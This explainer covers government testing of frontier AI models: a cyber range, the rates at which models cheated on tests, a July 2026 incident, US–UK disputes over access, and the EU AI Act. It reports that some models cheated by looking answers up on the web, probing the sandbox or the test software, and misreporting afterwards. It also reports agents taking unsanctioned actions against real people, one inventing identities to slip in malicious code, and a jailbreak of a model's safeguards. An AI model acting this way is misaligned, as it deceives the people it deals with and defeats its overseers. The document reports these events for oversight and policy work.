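The institute listed many caveats. No security team, human or AI, watched the simulated network or responded to the attack. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. The institute had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, since a run counted as a success once the model obtained one administrator's credential.

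The most serious flaw was a misconfigured router, which the institute's review had missed. It initially gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended, though no passwords. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could break into such a network from outside, but better evidence of what they could do once inside. The flaw matters less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same extra access and, if so, that access alone was not enough to succeed.

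The models might have done better with a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding them. The institute also tested them without internet access, which a real attacker could use to look things up. The Jakarta Post reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description fits the models' skills better than the danger to a particular company, which depends heavily on whether anyone is monitoring its network.

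The security company Irregular had reached a more cautious view of GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and Irregular's targets did not have Zero Energy's router fault. Irregular also measured how well the model avoided detection, which Zero Energy did not. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so the jump that the institute saw between the two models may not include a better ability to avoid detection.

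### A test can age while the institute builds it

Five months is a long time at the rates the institute has measured. While its staff design, build and secure a range, the length of task that models can complete grows by a factor of

$$2^{5/4.7} \approx 2.1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2^{5/8} \approx 1.5$$

depending on whether the doubling time is 4.7 or 8 months. At the faster rate, the designers have to aim at tasks about twice as long as today's best models can manage just to keep pace. If they want the range to stay useful for another five months, they have to aim more than four times as high.

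These factors are rough, because the doubling times come from short tasks, whereas Zero Energy is a whole network. They may also be too low, because models had already beaten the trend by May. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and that progress still overtook them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian.

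Running the finished test is quick by comparison. At the faster rate, the time horizon would grow by only about 11% in the three weeks between the first test of GPT-6.2 Astra and publication. Twelve runs of median length would take nearly eight days one after another, so the institute must have run several at once to finish in four days. At the median price, all twelve cost about $2,000. Neither computing time nor the price of tokens holds up a measurement like this one.

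A range can also be too hard. If every model fails it, the institute cannot tell how the models differ or anticipate the next jump in capability. Counting completed steps, as on The Last Ones, reduces this problem. The institute can also adapt an existing range. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and one starting position inside the network and one outside, and the institute plans to try it on other companies' models.

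### Models that cheat

A score measures an ability only if the model earned it in the intended way. In July 2026 the institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating on its cyber tests had tried to cheat. It counts as cheating any action outside the scope of the task, or against its explicit rules, that the model takes as a shortcut to the goal. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each:

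| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

That is between 37 and 67 runs per model. Some models searched the web for answers. Others tried to get around the limits of the sandbox, the closed-off test environment, or examined the software that ran the test. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so asking them is not a reliable check.

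If the institute's staff miss a successful cheat, they will overestimate the model's ability at that task. To catch cheats, they have to examine the run records, but these can be too long for people to check line by line. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in a median run of Zero Energy. In autumn 2026 the institute released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to inspect closely.

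Cheating inflates test scores, but a model that gets out of a sandbox has also shown a skill that matters for safety. The opposite problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The institute has tested ten methods of detecting it. Sandbagging would harm an early-warning system more than cheating would, because it would make a jump in capability look smaller or hide it.

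### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after the report on cheating, the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cyber tests, the institute found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It believes they caused no real harm.

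The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block harmful cyber activity, so they did not have to escape from anything, unlike in some of the break-ins that developers had disclosed that summer. One agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Another left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and some of those agents found and used what it had left. The institute could not establish whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world.

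Several causes lay in the test's design. The institute had not told the agents to keep off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. The task was almost impossible, which may have led them to try unusual methods. Nobody was watching the runs live, because the institute had not built its monitoring for that.

The institute made the incident public by 5 August. It decided to require staff to justify internet access for each test, to use real-time monitoring that blocks actions outside the task, and to design tests on the assumption that a capable model might exceed its instructions. On 1 October, just over nine weeks after the discovery, it published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Its list of posts gives no dates for a pause in its highest-risk tests, so it is unclear how much testing time it lost. Some work on the newest models continued. De Zoete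 told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, and on 28 September the institute published results on how often that model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

By November the institute had built the precautions into its tests, running Zero Energy offline and separately monitoring the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the exercise. These precautions take staff time that could go into new tests, and cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic. But an institute that harms outsiders during an evaluation may have to stop testing, and providers could become reluctant to give it their most capable models.

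### From a result to advice

Measuring a capability helps only if someone acts on the result, and the institute has no power to block a model. A private warning may lead the developer to strengthen that model's safeguards, but it doesn't protect organisations from other models with the same abilities, or from copies whose safeguards someone has removed. The institute has to publish advice to reach those organisations, so publishing is its main way of getting people to act.

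In April it ended its report on Mythos Preview by urging organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs. In December the NCSC gave the advice, in a post published alongside the Zero Energy results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could, perhaps even probably, break into some UK organisations' networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

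Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He advised them to disconnect systems that don't need internet access and fix weaknesses in the rest within hours. He also told them to replace old systems they cannot update or monitor, or else take them offline, and to rehearse their response to an attack. He acknowledged that this advice was not new but said it had become more urgent.

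The advice has a rough deadline, because Haigh expects open-weights models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, and no provider will be able to withdraw them. The institute found in July that open-weights models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests. If the same gap holds for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, open-weights models would match it between January and April 2027. April is more plausible for attacks on whole networks, since the gap was wider on the cyber ranges than on short tasks.

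It is doubtful that organisations can act that fast. The UK government's own monitoring service has helped to cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Eight days is still many times longer than the "hours" the NCSC recommends, and far longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's slowest likely route through Zero Energy would take. Private companies are free to ignore the NCSC's advice.

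The institute also does not publish many of its results. After the institute tested OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Raconteur counted only two detailed published evaluations, although the institute had by then tested 22 models. It can pass unpublished findings to developers and security agencies, but the organisations that have to defend themselves can act only on the findings they receive.

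## What happens when a model is withheld from government testers?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can force a developer to hand over a model. In September 2026, UK AISI acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's newest Mythos model. The US government has stronger tools, and in June 2026 it used export controls to stop the distribution of two Anthropic models for 18 days.

### What the voluntary agreements promise

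UK AISI receives models from major AI developers before release, under agreements that let it assess the models' capabilities and risks, The Indian Express reports. CAISI has agreements with at least five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had done so by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

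Developers that share their models get expert testing in return. The New York Times reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The companies then report back on their fixes.

Early access to a model varies in length and in which version testers receive. Testers had GPT-6.2 Astra for a few days, which is enough time to run an existing test but not to design a new one. In its July cyber tests, the institute was able to switch off the filters on harmful activity, but a developer may supply only the safeguarded version of a model. Publication also varies, and the institute keeps many of its results private.

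The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* notes that each company sets its own safety thresholds and judges whether its models meet them. The company's judgement therefore prevails when the institute disagrees.

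If a developer refuses access, UK AISI can wait and test the public version, or estimate the model's abilities from those of a similar model. It can also tell Parliament, or ask ministers to raise the matter with the company or the US government. CAISI has no more legal power than UK AISI. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, so a US developer has more to lose by refusing it.

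### The US framework for testing before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on the classified cyber tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

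The 30 days end when the first partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does. Mythos, for example, went to roughly 50 organisations in April, and Anthropic announced on the day of the order that it would expand access to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. Mondaq sees the reduction as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Thirty days is still ample time to run an existing test.

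The framework cannot legally delay a release. Section 3(c) of the order states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. A developer can decline to take part, or submit a model and then release it regardless of the test results. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) concludes that the government gained no authority to approve or block launches.

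CAISSI has only a minor role in the order. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are the lead agencies, and they just have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, CAISSI's parent agency. The NSA's director decides which models are covered.

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework on schedule by 1 August. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a government briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join the scheme without being able to read the framework.

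CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. There are good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret, since developers could train models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the rules of the procedure, which the Center for Democracy & Technology asked the White House to release.

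### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out licensing under the new framework, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic in a private letter. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the company needed US permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, probably because it had no reliable way to tell US citizens from everyone else.

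The warning had come from another company. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. That comparison is reassuring only if those models, once jailbroken, could do no more harm than Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5.

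Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public earlier that month, so detection, assessment, decision and action together took less than two weeks. Reversing the measure took longer. On 26 June Commerce allowed selected US companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Commerce could move this fast because it already had a legal power that it could use alone, by letter, without first publishing its case. The drawback is that other developers learned little about what the government requires. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. But neither side explained what Anthropic had changed in Fable 5 to get the controls lifted. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon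 over a separate dispute at the time, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether safety was the only consideration.

Ghaffary and Eastland report that the case raised questions about whether export controls can legally regulate access to AI models at all. The June order did not prevent the use of export controls, because its ban on licensing covers only its own section on testing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Anthropic complied and negotiated, Commerce withdrew the controls, and the legal question remains open.

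Export controls are also poorly suited to this problem. They distinguish users by nationality, but an American could exploit a jailbreak just as well as a foreigner. Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, the risk from US users would have remained. Foreign government testers would have needed permission from the US Commerce Department to check whether the safeguards worked.

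The shutdown hurt Anthropic, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics thought it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. It also affected OpenAI. While the Anthropic models were offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June Altman said that only partners approved by the administration would get it at first. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term norm but complied, so the government delayed a wider release with only a request.

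### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI, although similar US organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. The Cabinet Office publicly replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

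De Zoete, the institute's head, confirmed the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on the Greek news site enikos.gr.

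On 24 September Politico reported a possible explanation: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that the official described it as the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House did not immediately comment.

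The institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 is certain, while reports of the White House request come from officials who spoke anonymously. It is less clear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. Mint says only that the company appears to have followed it. ITPro described the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1.

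The testing of GPT-6 Astra does not show that OpenAI ignored the White House's request. The White House had reportedly asked companies only to let the US review models first, and OpenAI had also submitted GPT-6 Astra for US review.

The US government's stated reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The testing framework also gives federal agencies access before other trusted partners. This gives US defenders a head start, while allied countries with similar systems to protect are warned later. If a US review took the full 30 days and UK AISI then needed three weeks to test and publish, British organisations would receive the results about seven weeks after US testers first had the model.

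On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and was working with the US government and the developers. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan did not list all the models under test. Argon is a Google model, but Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so naming Argon showed little about access to those two companies' models.

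Better evidence came in November, when the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and took part in the early testing of Claude Fable 5.2. The Fable testing does not by itself show that Anthropic also gave the institute the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

### The AI Office and Mythos

In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, so the EU's AI Office did not have it. If what Anthropic told UK AISI was accurate, the AI Office did not have Mythos 5.1 in early September either. From 12 to 30 June, the export controls kept Mythos 5 from foreign nationals who lacked US permission.

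These facts do not show whether the office received Mythos 5 later in the summer or Mythos 5.2 in November, and the accounts of the dispute give no date for a first test. After Anthropic restored access in July, the office's staff could use Fable 5 as ordinary customers, with its safeguards in place.

Unlike UK AISI, the office has had a legal remedy since 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to demand access to a general-purpose AI model. If the Commission used that power on a model the White House wanted to review first, the provider would have to choose between meeting a legal duty in Europe and following its own government's request.

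### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Two more federal initiatives followed in the autumn. On 29 September, leaders of AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal evaluations of models, independent external audits and oversight by company boards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The accord gives the government no legal power to delay a release. A company's board might postpone a release after a bad audit, but it could already do that before the accord.

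In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend a federal response. Its work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report break-ins. Its role is advisory, so it cannot legally delay a release either.

The task force's 120-day term ends in early February 2027 if it began with the announcement, although the charter allows an extension. TechRadar considers this short term more useful than a commission that spends years on a report about obsolete models. But the UK institute estimates that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and at that rate it would grow by about 80% in 120 days.

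The White House may also be taking closer control of CAISI. On 12 October, The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

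Such a move would give the centre no new power to delay releases, but its findings could reach decision-makers sooner. The testers would also answer to the head of the office that reportedly asked companies to keep models from the British. They would then be less independent of the officials who decide which allies may see a model.

### What voluntary access is worth

Voluntary access was quick to set up. The UK founded its institute in 2023 without waiting for a law, and US agencies completed their framework in two months. A company that cooperates voluntarily also has reason to discuss weaknesses openly, whereas a company compelled by law might supply only what the law requires.

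De Zoete defended the arrangement even after the institute had missed Mythos 5.1. He argued in his letter that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". On this view, missing one model matters less if the institute can test a comparable one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on the institute's short cyber tasks, which gives this view some support.

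A substitute model is least useful when one developer is ahead. Without Mythos Preview, the institute would have had to wait for GPT-5.5, on which it reported 17 days after publishing its findings on Mythos Preview. Models with similar skills can also behave differently. In the institute's July incident, Mythos 5 took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to whether another will stay within its instructions or how well its safeguards will hold.

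Testers are also most likely to lose access when they need it most. The more dangerous a government believes a model to be, the more reason it has to restrict the model, and the more allied governments want to test it. The UK agreements cannot resolve this conflict, because the US government can pressure the developers and the UK has little power to counter that pressure.

The Commons committee lists the lack of a legal right of access as one of the main gaps in UK safeguards. Such a right would help if a company sold a model in the UK but refused to let the institute test it, but it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had supplied only to US organisations. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are in the US and China, outside UK jurisdiction.

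For now the government still relies on persuasion. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In October Narayan was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

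## What in the EU AI Act is set off by a jump in capabilities?

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to give the EU notices, risk assessments and incident reports, whereas UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements. But a jump in capabilities triggers few of the EU duties by itself. They apply mainly because a model's training used a great deal of computation, and a later jump doesn't change the model's legal class. After a jump, the provider may have to reassess the model and inform the AI Office, but usually only once the provider has noticed the change.

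The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the 2024 articles on classifying the most capable models, on their providers' extra duties, or on expert warnings.

### How a model comes to be classed as posing systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). These match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications.

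Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies have to reserve chips for a large training run in advance, so they can usually tell from their plans that a model will meet the condition. The notice can therefore arrive months before release, earlier than any other warning in the Act.

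The provider may argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. The Commission can reject the argument, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer. In a July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter asked for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for such challenges.

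The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, tools and number of users. In its online answers about AI agents, the Commission explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

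Designation is the only step in the classification process where officials look at what a particular model can do. It allows them to bring a small model with a dangerous skill under the rules, but they have to learn of the skill first. The chairs wrote in their statement that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier, because its staff constantly had urgent deadlines.

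### A worked example of the threshold

A common approximation for the computation used in training is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights) and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

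Take a model with 400 billion parameters that a company trains on 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

The model ends up at 3.6 times the threshold, which it crosses after about 4.2 trillion tokens, or 28% of the way through training. In a 90-day run at a steady pace, that is day 25. If the provider only found out that day, its notice would be due by day 39. In practice, the provider would know from its plans that the model would cross the threshold, so the two-week notice period would start earlier.

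Early notice gives the AI Office time to arrange access and specialists. It doesn't provide an assessment of the finished model's capabilities, because a quarter of the way through training, even the provider can only predict them.

The result also depends heavily on the model's design, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well under the threshold. The Act would then not presume systemic risk, though the model's capabilities could still qualify it as a systemic-risk model.

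### Jumps that set off no new notice

The Act has only one computation threshold. Once a model is above it, using three or ten times as much computation for training does not move the model into a stricter class. The leading companies' new models will probably exceed the threshold routinely, so a notice that another one has done so is little evidence of a jump in capabilities.

A provider that has already notified the Commission of a model may not have to do so again when it trains the model further. The notice requirement in Article 52 applies to each model, and the Code treats variants with different fine-tuning (additional training for a particular purpose) or different tools as versions of the same model.

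Better training methods can keep a capable model below the threshold. If they halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model as capable as the one in the example would need $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations after one year and $0.9 \times 10^{25}$ after two, when the presumption would no longer apply. In principle, the provider would still have to notify the Commission if the model matched the most advanced ones. But by then the most advanced models would probably be better too, and Article 51 names no benchmark for deciding whether a model matches them.

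Tools and settings can raise a model's performance without further training. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games this way, while the model's total training compute stayed the same.

Longer reasoning also doesn't count toward the threshold, which covers only computation used for training. Even if the Act counted it, it would add very little. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token when it answers. At that rate, the 400-billion-parameter model would use about $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations to process 73 million tokens, the number GPT-6.2 Astra used in a median attack on the UK institute's hardest cyber range. That much computation is less than a hundred-thousandth of the training threshold.

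The threshold can catch too many models as well as too few. The chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years, most of them far from the frontier. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people and could not examine that many models closely.

A provider can calculate whether a model will cross the computation threshold before building it, and the threshold is the same for every company. A capability threshold would require a finished model and an agreed test, and tests can give conflicting results, as ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch AI's index did in 2026. Computation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which providers must prepare, though it is poor at detecting a jump among models already in the class.

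### How long it takes to change the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware makes this necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under a power the law grants it. The threshold was still $10^{25}$ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

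After the Commission adopts the delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act. The act can enter into force sooner if both tell the Commission early that they will not object. Article 97, which governs the procedure, contains no separate emergency route.

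Unless both institutions agree to speed things up, a change thus takes three to six months after adoption, plus the time to draft it and consult national experts. The UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. Delegated acts suit slow corrections to the rules, but designation is quicker for a single unexpectedly capable model because it needs no such waiting period.

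### What providers must keep doing

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties apply throughout a model's life, so they can cover jumps in capabilities that do not trigger a new notice. But the article does not set how often a provider must test a model or how much additional risk is acceptable.

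The Code of Practice fills in these details. It is voluntary, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that providers who do not sign it must show equivalent compliance by other means. The 2024 Act also allowed the Commission to give a code general validity throughout the EU. The 2026 amendment removed that provision, so the Commission can no longer use this route to extend the Code to non-signatories.

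#### Risk tiers and forecasts

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it will assess and limit risks. The Code names four risks that every signatory must cover:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each of these, the provider defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. The Framework describes the safeguards the provider would need at each tier, so a response should already be planned when a model reaches a higher one. AI companies had already adopted this "if-then" approach voluntarily, and it has the same weakness here, because each provider sets its own tiers.

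The provider also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues point out that such forecasts could let authorities plan their response in advance.

The value of the forecasts depends on how accurate and recent they are. Even the UK institute's forecasts proved too low in 2026. A provider must review its Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the Framework is no longer adequate. At the institute's doubling time, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so a forecast updated only at the annual review could be badly out of date by then.

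#### Trigger points for fresh evaluation

Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. They could test a model every few weeks, after a certain amount of training, at a new stage of development, or before giving the model more users, tools or time to reason. Tests at these points can catch the improvements that the training threshold misses.

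Most trigger points depend on something that may accompany a jump, such as elapsed time or extra computation, rather than on the jump itself. If a jump comes between two trigger points, the provider may not notice it until the second. Closer spacing shortens the delay but takes more staff time and computing power. The Code lets the provider choose the spacing but requires it to explain the choice to the AI Office.

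If the results are concerning, the provider has to widen the assessment or carry out a full one. In a full assessment, it identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and decides whether they are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for abilities its tests missed and for improvements after testing. If the risks are too high, the provider has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It may also need to restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

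#### The Model Report and its updates

The AI Office learns the results mainly from the Model Report, which the provider must supply by the time it places the model on the market. The report explains why the provider considers the risks acceptable and names foreseeable conditions under which this would no longer hold. It also includes evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can use these samples to check whether the scores fairly reflect the model's behavior. The report must also outline how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ in capability, which gives the office some advance notice of possible jumps.

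The provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends a shorter interim report without delay. The interim report contains the justification but can leave out the detailed results. The office may therefore have the provider's conclusion for up to three weeks without the evidence needed to check it.

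The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think the report's justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation at the time of use, all of which can cause a jump in capabilities without a new notice under Article 52. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before the changed model goes on the market.

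The process is slower when an ability is newly discovered. The provider should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem, and then has five business days to send it to the AI Office. The good-faith extension of up to 15 business days can also apply. So if a provider learns that users have found a way to make its model carry out cyber-attacks, the Code sets no fixed date by which the office must receive the new assessment.

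For its most capable models, a signatory also sends an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. These reports help the office track gradual change, but six months is too long to wait for news of a jump.

#### External evaluation

Before release, independent outside evaluators must normally also test the model. They should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, run them and analyse the results. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were enough for UK AISI only because its range was already built.

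A provider may go without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risks. Specialists are scarce, so this exception could matter in practice.

The provider also needs no outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on short, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. There must also be no other reason to expect greater danger. This avoids repeated work on minor releases, but a low score can result from the test setup rather than the model's ability, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6 on one ARC-AGI-3 game. The Code guards against such errors by requiring tests with tools like those customers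 and likely attackers would have.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can discover an ability that the provider missed. The provider can delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, except in special cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Those six weeks may be enough to fix a weakness, but other organisations may not know during that time that they need to protect themselves.

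### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

Some jumps are discovered only because they lead to harm. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm, which start when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
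| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A provider must file a report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, and it can mark missing information as unknown. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which Zhang and colleagues think encourages companies to share information quickly. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

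The deadlines are short, but they start late if the provider is slow to connect the harm to its model. Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a company and the provider takes three weeks to find out. The provider's first report can then reach the AI Office almost four weeks after the attack. A provider that cannot see how people use its model, for example because the weights are open, may never find out.

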